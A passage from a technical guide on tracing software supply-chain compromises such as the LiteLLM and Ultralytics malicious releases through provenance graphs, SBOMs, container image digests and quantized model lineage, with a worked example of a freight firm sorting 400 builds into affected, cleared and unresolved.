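The shop now has to turn the advisory's list of malicious digests and its time window into a list of affected builds. A search for the package's name finds only the builds whose records mention it. A more thorough method is to join the records into a graph with a point for every artifact and every build. Arrows lead from each artifact to the builds that used it, and from each build to the artifacts it produced. The search starts at the artifacts with malicious digests and follows the arrows forward until it finds nothing new.

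### The forward search

```
reached  = the malicious digests
queue    = the malicious digests
affected = {}                  # build -> the artifact that led to it

while queue is not empty:
    artifact = remove one item from queue
    for build in used_by[artifact]:
        if build is not in affected:
            affected[build] = artifact
            for output in outputs_of[build]:
                if output is not in reached:
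                    add output to reached and to queue
```

The index `used_by` lists the builds that used an artifact, and `outputs_of` lists the artifacts that a build produced. Provenance records list inputs by build, so the shop has to read every record once to create `used_by`. Without that index, it would have to reread every record for each artifact in the queue.

Each artifact enters the queue at most once, and the search opens each build at most once. With A artifacts, B builds and E arrows, the running time is O(A + B + E), so it grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A company with 100,000 builds of 300 inputs each would have about 30 million input arrows, and an ordinary server can search that many in minutes. Investigators spend most of their effort finding arrows that nobody recorded.

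The search treats every output of an affected build as affected, because malicious code could have changed any file the job wrote. The results will include some harmless files, which the shop can examine later.

The search also saves the artifact that led to each build, so the shop can retrace the route and use it to decide what to do next. A training job that loaded `unzipper` exposed its credentials. A conversion job that only read the resulting weights also counts as affected, but it never ran `unzipper`. If the weights were in a format that can't run code, the concern is the converted model, not the job's credentials.

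### Builds that never mention the package

Suppose someone at the shop rebuilt a shared base image on 24 March with an unpinned `pip install litellm`, and on 2 April an engineer built `sorter`'s training image on top of it. The April build didn't download LiteLLM or name it in its requirements file, and its provenance record gives only the base image's digest, so a search of the April records for "litellm" finds nothing. A search by date also misses the build, because it ran nine days after the attack. The forward search reaches it by going from the malicious wheel to the March build, then from the base image to the April build.

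An SBOM of the April image might list the inherited package if the scanner recognised it and no later step had removed it. Only the record of the training job connects LiteLLM to the weights of the model trained in that image.

### Tools that ran beside the build

The evidence suggests that the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, even though no part of Trivy was ever in LiteLLM's packages. Scanners, linters, test packages and third-party workflow steps all run with access to the job's files, so the graph needs an arrow from each of them to the build.

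SBOMs are a poor source for these arrows because most are meant to describe the product. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) defines a component as outside code that ships with a product in executable form or runs as part of it. That definition suits someone checking the product for vulnerabilities, but it excludes a scanner that ran once in CI. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes build and test dependencies as false positives that contaminate an SBOM.

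LiteLLM's scanning job installed Trivy from a Linux package repository, so a list of the job's Python packages would not have included it either. The shop has to get the names and versions of such tools from the job log or the workflow file.

Disks, caches and credentials can connect builds, just as packages and tools can. If a self-hosted runner isn't wiped between jobs, its disk is an output of one job and an input to the next. So is a cache that several jobs share. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker appears to have uploaded the malicious packages directly, so no build record links them to the job that leaked the token. To capture such links, the shop can add each credential to the graph as a point, with arrows from the jobs that could read it and arrows to everything published with it afterwards. This will flag many legitimate releases, so it is better to keep everything flagged this way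 on a separate list and check whether each release has a matching build.

### Affected, cleared and unresolved

Each build gets one of three results.

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Affected | Records show that the build took in a malicious artifact or the output of another affected build |
| Cleared | The build ended before the attacker uploaded the malicious file, or records account for everything the build could have taken in and every item is clean |
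| Unresolved | Neither condition holds |

An outside artifact is clean if its digest is known and is not on the malicious list. A version number is enough when no malicious file shares it. An artifact that the shop made itself is clean only if the build that made it is cleared. For builds that ended after the upload, this gives a simple rule:

result of a build = the worst result among its inputs

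From worst to best, the results are "affected", "unresolved" and "cleared". Any input the shop cannot identify counts as unresolved. The shop applies the rule to builds in the order of the arrows, so it knows the result for a base image before it reaches the images built on it.

One unresolved base image can therefore leave hundreds of later builds unresolved. It makes sense to investigate the unresolved builds with the most descendants first. The shop can count a build's descendants by running the forward search from that build as if it were malicious.

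Clearing a build takes positive evidence that it is clean, because a search can also come back empty when the log has expired or the record uses a different name for the package. Kainan and Hershman apply the same principle to records of AI coding agents, where a missing session "is not a pass". They point out that GitHub accepts a required check that reports "skipped", so their check has to fail outright when it finds no evidence. Similarly, a search script should return "unresolved" instead of "no matches" for a build whose log is gone.

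It is much easier to account for everything a build could have taken in if the build had limited network access. If a runner can download packages only from the company mirror, the mirror's log covers every new download, and the shop then has to check only the base image, the cached layers and whatever was already on the runner. If the runner had open internet access, the shop needs an installation report from every install command and a full log showing that nothing else fetched code. Many builds from the exposure window will not meet that standard, and more may remain unresolved than are cleared.

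A cleared result applies only to the digests that the shop searched for, so it lapses when the advisory adds a version.

### What to use when provenance is missing

Many builds will have no provenance record, or one that gives only the commit and the base image. The shop can then look for other evidence, in roughly this order.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile from the build's commit | Which packages the build should have installed | Whether the build followed it |
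| Install log | Which packages the installer fetched or installed in that job | Packages from the base image, cached layers or other commands |
| Mirror or proxy log | That a machine fetched the file, and when | Which job fetched it, if several shared an address, and whether the job installed it |
| Cache contents | That some job using the cache fetched the file | Which job that was. A missing file proves little, because caches delete old files |
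| Surviving image, scanned layer by layer | That the package is in the image, and in which layer | Packages that ran only in an earlier build stage |
| Build time | That a build which ended before the upload is clean | Whether any later build is affected |

The lockfile comes first because the shop can find it in the repository within seconds. If the lockfile differs from the install log, the shop should rely on the log.

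A lockfile can show that a build is unaffected if the installer rejected anything not listed in it and nothing else in the job could download code. But few Python projects have one. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) found a lockfile in the main directory of only 23 of 243 Python projects that used the package manager Poetry. They tried to generate the missing lockfiles automatically and succeeded for 42 of the other 220.

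A lockfile can show whether a build was affected only if it was saved when the build was made. When a lockfile is generated after an attack, the package manager chooses from the versions available at that point. PyPI has usually removed the malicious version by then, so the new lockfile would look clean whether or not the original build was affected.

When pip finds that a required package is already installed, the install log normally shows "Requirement already satisfied" with the version, and pip doesn't download anything. A script that searches only for download lines will therefore miss inherited packages. The message appears only for packages that the command needed, so the log won't show any other inherited packages.

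A mirror log may show that the address 10.0.4.17 fetched the malicious wheel at 11:02. If only one job was running behind that address at the time, the organization has probably found the build. If forty runners shared the address, all forty remain candidates until another record distinguishes them. A cache gives even less detail, but finding the malicious file there proves that at least one job fetched it, so an organization that has found no affected build has missed one.

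### Scanning a surviving image

Most scanners examine an image with all its layers merged, as it appears in a running container, so they miss any file that a later layer deleted. *ORCA* (Bufalino, Blaise and Secci, 2025) presents a scanner that unpacks each layer separately and reconstructs the history of each file. It also recovers part of the original build script from the image's metadata, which can reveal software that the build downloaded directly from a web address. In the paper's tests, the scanner covered a median of 40% more files than Docker Scout and Syft. Of the open-source tools the paper compared, only Grype could be set to scan every layer.

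Scanning by layer fails if someone has merged the layers into one to save space. It also misses a package that a single instruction both installed and removed, because a layer stores only the differences between the filesystem before and after the instruction. Finding the malicious package in a layer is good evidence that the build, or the build of its base image, included it, but not finding it doesn't by itself show that the build was unaffected.

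Scanners can also miss installed software. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 Docker Hub images, 51% of which contained software installed without a package manager. Common SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. If the shop has the digests of the files inside the malicious package, it can compare them with every file in every image layer, without relying on a scanner to recognise the package.

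The scanner itself runs on the shop's machines and has access to their files. Trivy is one of the most common SBOM generators, and anyone who installed its newest version on 19 March to respond to an attack could have installed malware. The shop should use a release from before the incident and check its digest.

### What build time can and cannot decide

A build that finished before the attacker uploaded the file cannot contain it, so investigators can rule the build out by its end time alone. This usually rules out most of the archived builds immediately.

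Any later build stays unresolved until the shop has checked its base image, cached layers and other inputs, because the build time alone isn't enough to tell whether it is affected.

### How often SBOMs miss Python packages

An organization that has SBOMs will probably search them first, so it matters how many packages they miss. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four SBOM generators on 200 Python repositories. They installed each project's dependencies in a clean environment, listed what pip had installed, and compared that list with the SBOMs.

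The last column of the table below is the product of the two averages. This is a rough estimate of how often a search for both the package's name and its exact version would succeed.

| Generator | Installed packages it listed | Correct version, for packages it listed | Both correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 69.8% | 46% |
| GitHub SBOM Tool | 57.3% | 21.6% | 12% |
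| Syft | 34.1% | 31.0% | 11% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 27.4% | 9% |

Suppose 1,000 builds ran during the exposure window and 200 of them were affected. With the best generator in the table, a search for the name and exact version would find about 92 of the 200. The other 908 builds would show no match, but 108 of them, or 12%, would be affected. A team that cleared every build without a match would leave more affected builds in service than it found.

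GitHub's SBOMs are least reliable for unpinned builds, which were the most exposed to the LiteLLM attack and so are the ones the shop most needs to check. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 entries for Python libraries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs. In 62% of cases, the project's requirements file named the library but gave no version. In the rest, the library did not appear in that file at all. GitHub's tool also leaves out transitive dependencies when their parent has no version. If `sorter`'s requirements file lists `loader` without a version, the SBOM may omit `unzipper`.

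Reichmann and colleagues found the same weakness in a controlled test. They wrote two small packages, used them in test projects in six languages, and ran five SBOM generators on the projects. Syft and Trivy failed every Python test except the one with a pinned version, because by default they do not fill in a version that the project leaves open. Another generator, cdxgen, listed wrong versions beside the right one. No generator in any language detected a package when the researchers copied its source file into the project, so a team that had pasted in code from a malicious library would have to search its source files for that code.

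*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier comparison, reports lower figures for Python. Syft found 12% of packages and Microsoft's tool 24%, about a third of what Bhuiyan and colleagues measured. GitHub's tool did best at 58.5% but produced usable results for only 36 of the 100 repositories. The two studies scored the tools against different reference lists. Wang and colleagues compiled theirs from each project's files and import statements, and 74% of the packages on their list had no stated version. Bhuiyan and colleagues used the packages pip installed, which is closer to what the shop wants to know.

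Both studies generated SBOMs from source repositories. A scan of a finished image should do better with ordinary Python packages, because it can read the `.dist-info` directories. When Zhou and colleagues gave Syft and Trivy 65 Python lockfiles, the tools listed all 1,997 packages correctly. The lockfiles were also the answer key, so this shows only that the tools read lockfiles accurately.

A search can also miss a package because of its name. Wang and colleagues found SBOMs that put "pip:" before a package's name, and they warn that import names can mislead a generator because they may differ from package names, as when programs import `opencv-python` as `cv2`. *Mind the Gap* adds that generators do not always correctly handle projects that use Poetry, Pipenv or setuptools. In *SBOMproof*, Bufalino and Blaise (2025) found that generators and vulnerability scanners are largely incompatible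 for operating-system packages in base images, so a scanner may fail to match a package that the SBOM lists.

Different SBOM generators also produce very different lists for the same project. Wang and colleagues measured an average agreement of about 10% between pairs of generators on Python packages. When they compared each generator with its own version from a year earlier, agreement averaged 47%. If an old SBOM lacks a package that a new one contains, the cause may be an upgraded generator rather than a change in the build.

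Given these error rates, the shop should search SBOMs for the package's name without a version, ignore differences in capitalization and punctuation, and remove prefixes such as "pip:". If an entry has no version, or has a range that includes the malicious one, the build is unresolved.

A match also needs checking if the SBOM came from source code. In tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues, at most 44% of the Python components that a generator listed were among the packages pip installed. An install log or a surviving image can confirm whether the matched build is affected.

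### Tools that store and search the graph

The best-documented open tool for this work is GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition). It collects security records about software into a graph database and is designed to match records that refer to the same thing. Google (2022) announced it as a joint project with Kusari, Purdue University and Citi. The first version could combine SLSA provenance with SBOMs, which is necessary for tracing a library to the models built with it.

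According to ADMIN Magazine's *GUAC 1.0 Released*, GUAC can collect SBOMs from file systems, cloud storage, image registries and code repositories, then relate packages, programs and container images to one another. *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025) describes the core functions as stable and some newer features as experimental.

GUAC's *Query for a patch plan via CLI Demo* describes a query close to the forward search. The user enters a package that has a vulnerability or contains malware, and GUAC finds the packages that depend on it. It returns a link to a picture of this part of the graph, along with a list of "frontiers", the places where someone could fix the problem, starting with the package itself. The shop could use such a list to plan the order of its rebuilds, since rebuilding `sorter` before its base image would bring the malicious package back.

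GUAC's *Query Vulnerability via CLI Demo* works in the opposite direction, starting from an image's SBOM and looking for vulnerabilities in the image or anything it depends on. This is a quick way to check one important system, but the shop would have to repeat it for every image to get a full list.

The patch-plan demonstration starts from a package URL, a standard identifier such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8`. The identifier contains a name and usually a version, but no digest, so it would not distinguish the false `torchtriton` from the real one if both had the same version number. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that a package URL has no version when the SBOM lacks an exact one, so a search for 1.82.8 may miss that entry. The shop should also search for the package URL without a version.

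A small team can run the forward search without a graph database. It needs only two tables, one of builds with their inputs and one of builds with their outputs, and either a short script or a standard database that supports recursive queries. The team can then easily add arrows that SBOM tools leave out, such as those from scanners, shared caches and persistent runners.

Kainan and Hershman propose a similar index of session logs for AI coding agents. If a tool or model turns out to be compromised, an investigator could look up every session that used it and then the commits those sessions produced. The forward search would also start from those commits, because a compromised agent can add malicious code to a repository without installing a package.

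GUAC's patch-plan query returns only the dependents it can find in its records. The shop still has to review the builds missing from the results and decide which it can clear.

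## Finding the systems that run them, with a worked example

The search gives the shop a list of affected and unresolved builds. Before it can switch anything off, the shop has to find the containers, devices and models that came from each build. It also has to find containers that have since stopped, because a container that ran for only ten minutes could still have leaked its credentials.

Investigators can trace a container image by matching the digest in the build record of the job that produced it to the digest that the machine running it can usually report. Models are harder to trace because almost every change to the weights creates a new file with a new digest.

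### The October release and its moving tags

The LiteLLM compromise of 21 October 2026 spread as both a package and a container image. Help Net Security gives the times for PyPI and Docker's registry, and TecnoAndroid adds those for GitHub's container registry.

| Where | What was malicious | Available on 21 October (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 11:39 to 13:23 |
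| Docker Hub | The image behind `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` | 11:46 to 14:20 |
| GitHub's container registry | The same tags, on the standard, database and non-root versions of the image | 11:46 to about 13:51 |

These times are safer to search by than the "4:00 AM PST" given for the attack in LiteLLM's first notice. Read literally, that is 12:00 UTC, and a search starting then would miss the first 21 minutes on PyPI. California was still on daylight time, so the writer probably meant 11:00 UTC. LiteLLM (2026) also warns that its 21 October incident post contains beliefs that turned out to be wrong or incomplete, and refers readers to its 23 October post instead. A team that copied its search terms on the first day should check them again.

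A server that ran LiteLLM's ready-made image never installed the package with pip, so it has no installation log. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) therefore tells users to check which images they pulled or ran during the window, as well as which packages they installed.

The deployment file for such a server may give the version only as `latest`, which *LiteLLM release versioning is changing* (Jiang, 2026) describes as a rolling pointer to the newest stable release. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* therefore advises matching the launch history with the image's exact identifier.

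On 21 October, the older tag `main-stable` pointed to the malicious image, although Jiang had written in May that LiteLLM planned to stop publishing the tag on 30 June. That announcement could mislead a team into assuming that an old deployment using the tag had stayed on a June version.

LiteLLM's enterprise customers were unaffected if they used its private registry, so an investigator also has to check which registry an image came from.

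### What Kubernetes reports

A pod's description in Kubernetes contains two names for each image. One is the name that the deployment requested, and the other identifies the image that the machine started. For one `sorter` pod they might be:

```
spec.containers[0].image
    registry.shop/sorter:1.4

status.containerStatuses[0].imageID
    registry.shop/sorter@sha256:a71e…
```

The shop should compare each pod's `imageID` with the digests from the affected builds. This gives a list of affected pods within minutes, even if someone has moved the tag since the pods started.

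Comparing digests can miss a match because one image may have several. An image built for several processor types has a digest for each version and another for the index that lists them. The pod may report the index's digest while the advisory or build record gives only the digest for one processor's version. Some container software instead reports the digest of the image's configuration. The shop can avoid these missed matches by saving all of the digests when it builds an image. It should also search the separate list of init containers, which run briefly before the main ones and can leak the same credentials.

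Some containers run on a single machine under Docker, without Kubernetes. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* gives a `docker inspect` command that reads the digest of an image after a pull. That digest describes the copy now on the machine, so if a container started before the latest pull, the shop should use Docker to check which image that container uses.

Kubernetes keeps little record of what ran last week. When it deletes a pod, it also deletes the pod's status, and by default the cluster keeps events such as "pulled image" for only an hour. A deployment normally keeps its ten previous versions, but these record the image name that was requested, which may be a tag. A small program that watches for pod changes and copies each `imageID`, start time and stop time to an archive would fill the gap. The archive should also record each pod's machine and service account (the identity it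 ran under), since the shop will need both when it lists exposed credentials.

### Deployment and registry pull logs

Without such an archive, the shop can combine two other logs. A deployment log shows that someone asked the production cluster to run `sorter:1.4` at 15:10. A registry log shows that a machine in that cluster pulled digest `a71e…` at 15:11. Together, the logs are good evidence that the image ran there. Neither is enough alone, because a deployment can fail before any container starts, and a vulnerability scanner can pull an image without running it.

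Some registries log the requested tag but not the digest. The shop can still work out the digest if the registry keeps a history of pushes, which shows where the tag pointed at 15:11.

Pull logs undercount containers because a machine that already has the image can start fifty more containers from it without contacting the registry. Even a single pull is therefore a reason to check that machine for containers. The absence of a pull is useful evidence only if the log covers the whole period and every route to the image. An engineer may have copied the image to a second registry or exported it to a file for a customer. An intact copy normally keeps its digest, so the shop can search for that digest in every registry it owns.

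### Training jobs and notebooks

A training job may finish and disappear days before anyone looks for it. The job scheduler usually keeps the job's number, its machines, and its start and end times. The shop also needs the digest of the training image and the location and digest of every checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the job saves during training).

One job number can cover several images. Suppose `sorter`'s training job started at 09:00 from a clean image tagged `sorter-train:latest`. Its machine failed at 12:30, and the scheduler restarted the job on another machine, which pulled whatever image the tag pointed to by then. The restarted job kept its number and continued from its last checkpoint. If the scheduler stored only the first image's digest, the job would look clean even if the second image was compromised. The shop should record the image for each attempt and the time of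 each checkpoint, so that it can tell which attempt wrote which weights.

Notebooks, the interactive documents in which many engineers try out code, are harder to trace. An engineer can open one from a clean image and type `pip install litellm` into a cell. This doesn't change the image's digest, and the engineer may delete the cell afterwards. The proxy or mirror log is usually the best place to look, if it records the user and not just an address shared by the whole notebook service.

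The package can also outlast the session. When pip can't write to the shared package directory, it installs into the user's home directory, which many notebook services keep on a permanent disk. Even if the next session starts from a clean image, it may attach the same disk and run the malicious startup file again. An investigator should attach the disk to a separate machine and read the directory without running Python from that disk.

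### Edge devices

Cameras, shop tills and warehouse scanners often run models without a permanent network connection. The system that manages them typically records which version it assigned to each device and which version the device last reported. The reported version is better evidence, but it may be weeks old. A device that was offline on 21 October could also have received the malicious image later from an on-site server that stored a copy.

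Many devices keep two copies of their software so they can return to the old one if an update fails. A device that has reported a clean version may still have the affected one on its second partition, and a failed update could cause the device to run it again. The shop should ask for the digests of both copies and keep any silent device on the unresolved list until it reports.

### From a model back to the job that made it

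If a server loads its model from storage when it starts, its `imageID` doesn't identify the weights, so the shop needs a log entry with the digest of the model file the server loaded.

A model registry, which stores successive versions of a model, can connect that file to a training job. MLflow, for example, can link a model version to the run that created it. But an engineer can register a file without naming a run, and the run's record may not include the digest of its container image. Registries often let users attach a label such as "production" to one version and move it later, so a history of those moves has to be kept, as with an image tag.

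The digest itself connects two files only when their bytes are the same.

| What someone did with the weights | Does the digest change? | Record that connects the result to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or renamed the file | No | None needed, since the digests match |
| Saved the same numbers in another format | Yes | Conversion job, with both digests |
| Fine-tuned the model | Yes | Training job, with the digest of the starting model |
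| Added an adapter, a small file of extra weights | Not for the original file | Server log, with the digests of both files |
| Merged several models | Yes | Merge job, with the digest of every parent |
| Quantized the model | Yes | Conversion job, with both digests and the settings |

If an affected job trained only an adapter, the main model's digest stays correct, so a search for that digest would miss the problem. Spoczynski and Melara note that a server may combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime, and that current attestation systems can't cover such a combination while still checking its parts efficiently.

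### Quantized models and their missing parents

Quantization causes particular trouble because the people who quantize a public model are often not the people who trained it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this for GGUF, a file format that people use to run quantized models on their own machines with the program llama.cpp. A publisher may sign the full-precision weights, but users typically run a quantized file. The paper describes the conversion as:

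Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file, T is the conversion, and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision for each part of the model. C is a calibration file of statistics from running the model on sample text, which the tool uses to help identify the weights that need the most accuracy. M covers the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, and other material that isn't weights. E is the environment, including the tool's version, the compiler and the type of processor.

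A signature on W therefore doesn't determine the other four inputs or which Q a user should accept. Signing Q doesn't solve the problem either, because its publisher could have made it from any weights.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file they could assess. None recorded the build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Only 19 of the 198 model cards named the llama.cpp release. The original weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories, counting copies from the original publisher, and for 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision weights. Most users could therefore get the files used to build the model but not the full build instructions.

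Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four of the repositories using only what the publisher had disclosed, and one came out identical. They then supplied two missing settings: the exact precision of each tensor, or block of weights, and whether the compiler combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. With these settings, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary x86 processor, and five matched on an ARM processor. The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release and matched none of the six builds they tried.

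All eight files came from one publisher, one of the few that name the llama.cpp release on their model cards, so the success rate for a typical repository could be much lower.

The same method can help with tracing, although the paper is about verifying published files. Suppose the shop finds a quantized model with no history and suspects that it came from `sorter`'s affected weights. The shop can quantize those weights again and compare the result with the model it found. A match is very strong evidence that the model came from those weights. A mismatch proves little unless the shop has reproduced the original conditions, because Liu and Tsai found that three of four quantization formats gave different files on ARM and x86 processors with the default builds.

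Repeating the work on the same machine with the same program is much more reliable. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 configurations ten more times, and each one produced the same file every time. So the shop should keep the image of its conversion tool and record the processor type. It should compare the tensors instead of the whole file, since the tool can write the calibration file's local path into the metadata, which can change the digest even if the tensors are identical.

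The calibration file is also worth keeping. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The median difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

For its own models, the shop needs to recreate a file only when the conversion job's record of both digests is missing.

### A worked example: 400 builds

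An invented freight firm uses AI models to read shipping documents and answer customers' questions. It completed 400 builds on 21 and 22 October 2026, and starts its search for LiteLLM 1.107.0 at 09:00 UTC on 23 October. All its runners begin each job with an empty disk. They download packages through a proxy that logs every file but stores none, so the search window for packages closes at 13:23, when PyPI's does. The window for LiteLLM's own images closes at 14:20, when the last tags on Docker Hub stopped pointing to the malicious version.

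The firm has full records for 290 builds, including the base image's digest, an installation report and a complete log. The records list LiteLLM 1.107.0 in nine of these builds. The other 281 seem unaffected.

Another 30 builds have incomplete records, such as a lockfile and part of an install log. The firm uses the proxy's log to fill in the missing downloads. Four builds fetched the malicious package, and the firm can clear 22. The last four ran behind an address that several runners shared. One of those runners fetched the package, but the firm can't tell which.

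The remaining 80 have records only of their start and end times. The firm clears the 61 that finished before 11:39. Among the other 19, it finds the package in the surviving images of two. It clears 11 because the proxy log accounts for all their downloads and their images contain only clean base layers. For the last six, the images are gone and the log is ambiguous.

| Records | Builds | Affected | Cleared | Unresolved |
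|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 290 | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| Thin | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| None, finished before 11:39 | 61 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| None, finished later | 19 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total, taking each build alone** | **400** | **15** | **375** | **10** |
| **Total, after following base images** | **400** | **27** | **363** | **10** |

The last row differs because one of the 15 affected builds made a base image. That build ran at 12:04 on 21 October and installed LiteLLM without a pinned version. Over the next day and a half, 12 of the 281 apparently clear builds used that image. Their installation reports don't list LiteLLM, but the forward search finds them through the base image's digest.

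If the firm had stopped at the first total, it would have missed 12 of its 27 affected builds, or 44%. No other affected or unresolved build supplied an image to a later build, so the unresolved total stays at ten.

The firm now has 37 builds that it can't clear. It compares their digests with those in its pod statuses, device manager and registry pull logs.

| State at 09:00 on 23 October | Builds | Evidence |
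|---|---|---|
| Running | 14, of which 11 are affected and 3 unresolved | A pod or device reports the digest |
| Ran and stopped | 5 | A production or training machine pulled the image, and an archived pod status shows that it ran |
| Never deployed | 18 | Complete pull logs show no production machine, training machine or device that fetched it |

Thirteen of the 14 running builds appear in the clusters' pod statuses. The other runs on document scanners in the firm's depots, which only the device manager lists. Each build can also run in many places. One affected image has 20 pods in two clusters, and the pods in one cluster can reach a customer database that the others can't.

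The 18 builds that never left the build system matter too, because their runners had credentials for the package proxy, the image registry and the cloud account. After the March attack, Datadog Security Labs advised treating all credentials of any CI job that had installed the package as exposed, whatever happened to the job's output. The firm in this example follows that advice, and includes the runners of unresolved builds until it can rule them out.

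Comet had to make a similar distinction in March. Its *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's production services ran pinned images and were never at risk. Comet still replaced all potentially exposed CI credentials within hours, before finishing its investigation. It also scanned its developers' machines and found no malicious version.

There was less time to respond in October. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems. The credentials came from CI runners and Kubernetes machines, and the attacker checked whether they gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. If the freight firm's base-image job leaked a key at 12:04, the attacker could have been testing it by about 16:30 that afternoon, more than a day before the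 firm began its search.

Of the five builds that ran and stopped, three were services that newer releases had replaced. The other two ran as training jobs, both from images built on the affected base. The firm's search of CI builds had not included the training platform's own records, which show that the two jobs wrote three checkpoints.

Two of the checkpoints are still in storage, and no later job or server has read them. A conversion job quantized the third on the afternoon of 22 October, and the firm deployed the quantized model as its document reader. The serving container uses an image from September, downloads the model when it starts, and has never contained LiteLLM.

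The firm finds this service because the conversion job recorded the checkpoint as its input and the quantized file as its output, and the server logs the quantized file's digest whenever it loads the model. An image search would miss the service because its image has a clean digest and isn't among the 14 running builds. Searching servers for the checkpoint's digest would also miss it, because quantization produced a different file. The firm adds the service to its list of running systems to deal with and decides separately whether it can keep any of the three checkpoints.

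## Checking whether the build records can be trusted

The freight firm cleared most of its builds because their records contained nothing malicious. An attacker who controlled a pipeline could have made those records misleading. A signature check would not reveal this, because the signature only identifies who made the record, and a hijacked pipeline still signs whatever it builds.

An investigator therefore has to compare the record with evidence the attacker did not control, such as the publisher's source repository or a log that another company keeps. The right comparison depends on how the attacker published the malware, as attacks on Ultralytics in 2024 and on LiteLLM in October 2026 show.

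### Ultralytics: a poisoned cache and a leftover token

In the Ultralytics attack of December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of the company's `ultralytics` package in two rounds, using a different method each time. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how investigators told the methods apart.

| | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers published them | Through the project's own release workflow | By direct upload with a PyPI token |
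| Where the malware came from | The build cache | Files the attackers made elsewhere |
| Attestation | Valid | None |
| Matching activity in the source repository | Yes | None |

A build cache saves files from one job so that later jobs don't have to download or compile them again. On GitHub, several workflows in a repository can share a cache, and some of them run when an outsider proposes a change. If an attacker gets one of those workflows to save a malicious file, the release job may later restore it and produce a malicious package from a clean commit. For this reason, PyPI advises against using shared caches in release builds.

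The attestations on versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were accurate, since the genuine workflow had built the packages from the genuine repository. Fuller SLSA provenance might also have omitted the cache.

But the attestations did save the investigators time. Together with Sigstore's public log, they showed that the workflow, not someone using a stolen token, had published the first packages. The malicious code was therefore either already in the repository or had entered during the build, and the investigators later traced it to the cache.

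For the second round, the attackers used a PyPI token that the workflow could still read. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Nobody had revoked it, and PyPI lets projects use tokens alongside Trusted Publishing because some build platforms don't support Trusted Publishing. Investigators recognised these uploads because they had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository.

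The project's maintainer said that the attack had bypassed provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, whose analysis PyPI recommends, replied that the signing had worked and had helped the audit. "Bypassed" reasonably describes only the second round, in which the attackers published without any provenance. In the first round, the signing system worked as designed.

Woodruff has the better argument about the investigation, but the maintainer's complaint makes sense from a user's point of view. The attestations didn't protect anyone who ran `pip install ultralytics` that week, because pip didn't compare them with anything. PyPI acknowledges that such attacks will become less effective only once tools save a project's expected provenance and check new releases against it.

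### Mini Shai-Hulud: one campaign, many publishers

On 11 May 2026, researchers at the security company Aikido discovered a coordinated attack that became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM reports that the attackers put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two packages on PyPI. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library for using Mistral AI's models.

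Some of the campaign's malicious releases carried valid provenance, but `mistralai` 2.4.6 may not have, because a campaign of this size involves many publishers with different release processes. An investigator therefore has to look up the attestation for each file. If the index has already removed the file, a saved lockfile may still contain its publisher details.

If `mistralai` 2.4.6 had an attestation from Mistral's usual workflow, the investigator would look for a compromise in the repository or the build, as with the first malicious Ultralytics packages. If earlier versions had attestations but this one did not, a stolen token would be more likely.

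LiteLLM's maintainers could rule it out without checking any signature because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and neither installs nor imports `mistralai`. A user who had installed `mistralai` 2.4.6 in the same environment for another purpose was still exposed, since the malware ran when a program imported the package.

### LiteLLM: from a leaked key to a signed release

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after the March attack. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM ran releases from a private repository through Trusted Publishers, signed its images, and allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to publish. In October, an attacker used this process to release malware.

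LiteLLM's first updates suggested that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal deployment, probably after exploiting a recently patched flaw. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gave a different sequence of events, which LiteLLM now treats as authoritative.

1. **27 May.** Someone committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI coding agents. The team quickly overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
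2. **10 October.** The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that its agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no added restrictions, so the attacker could now control every repository.
3. **After the first theft.** The attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories to run workflows that sent out CI secrets. This produced GitHub tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights, as well as tokens for other systems.
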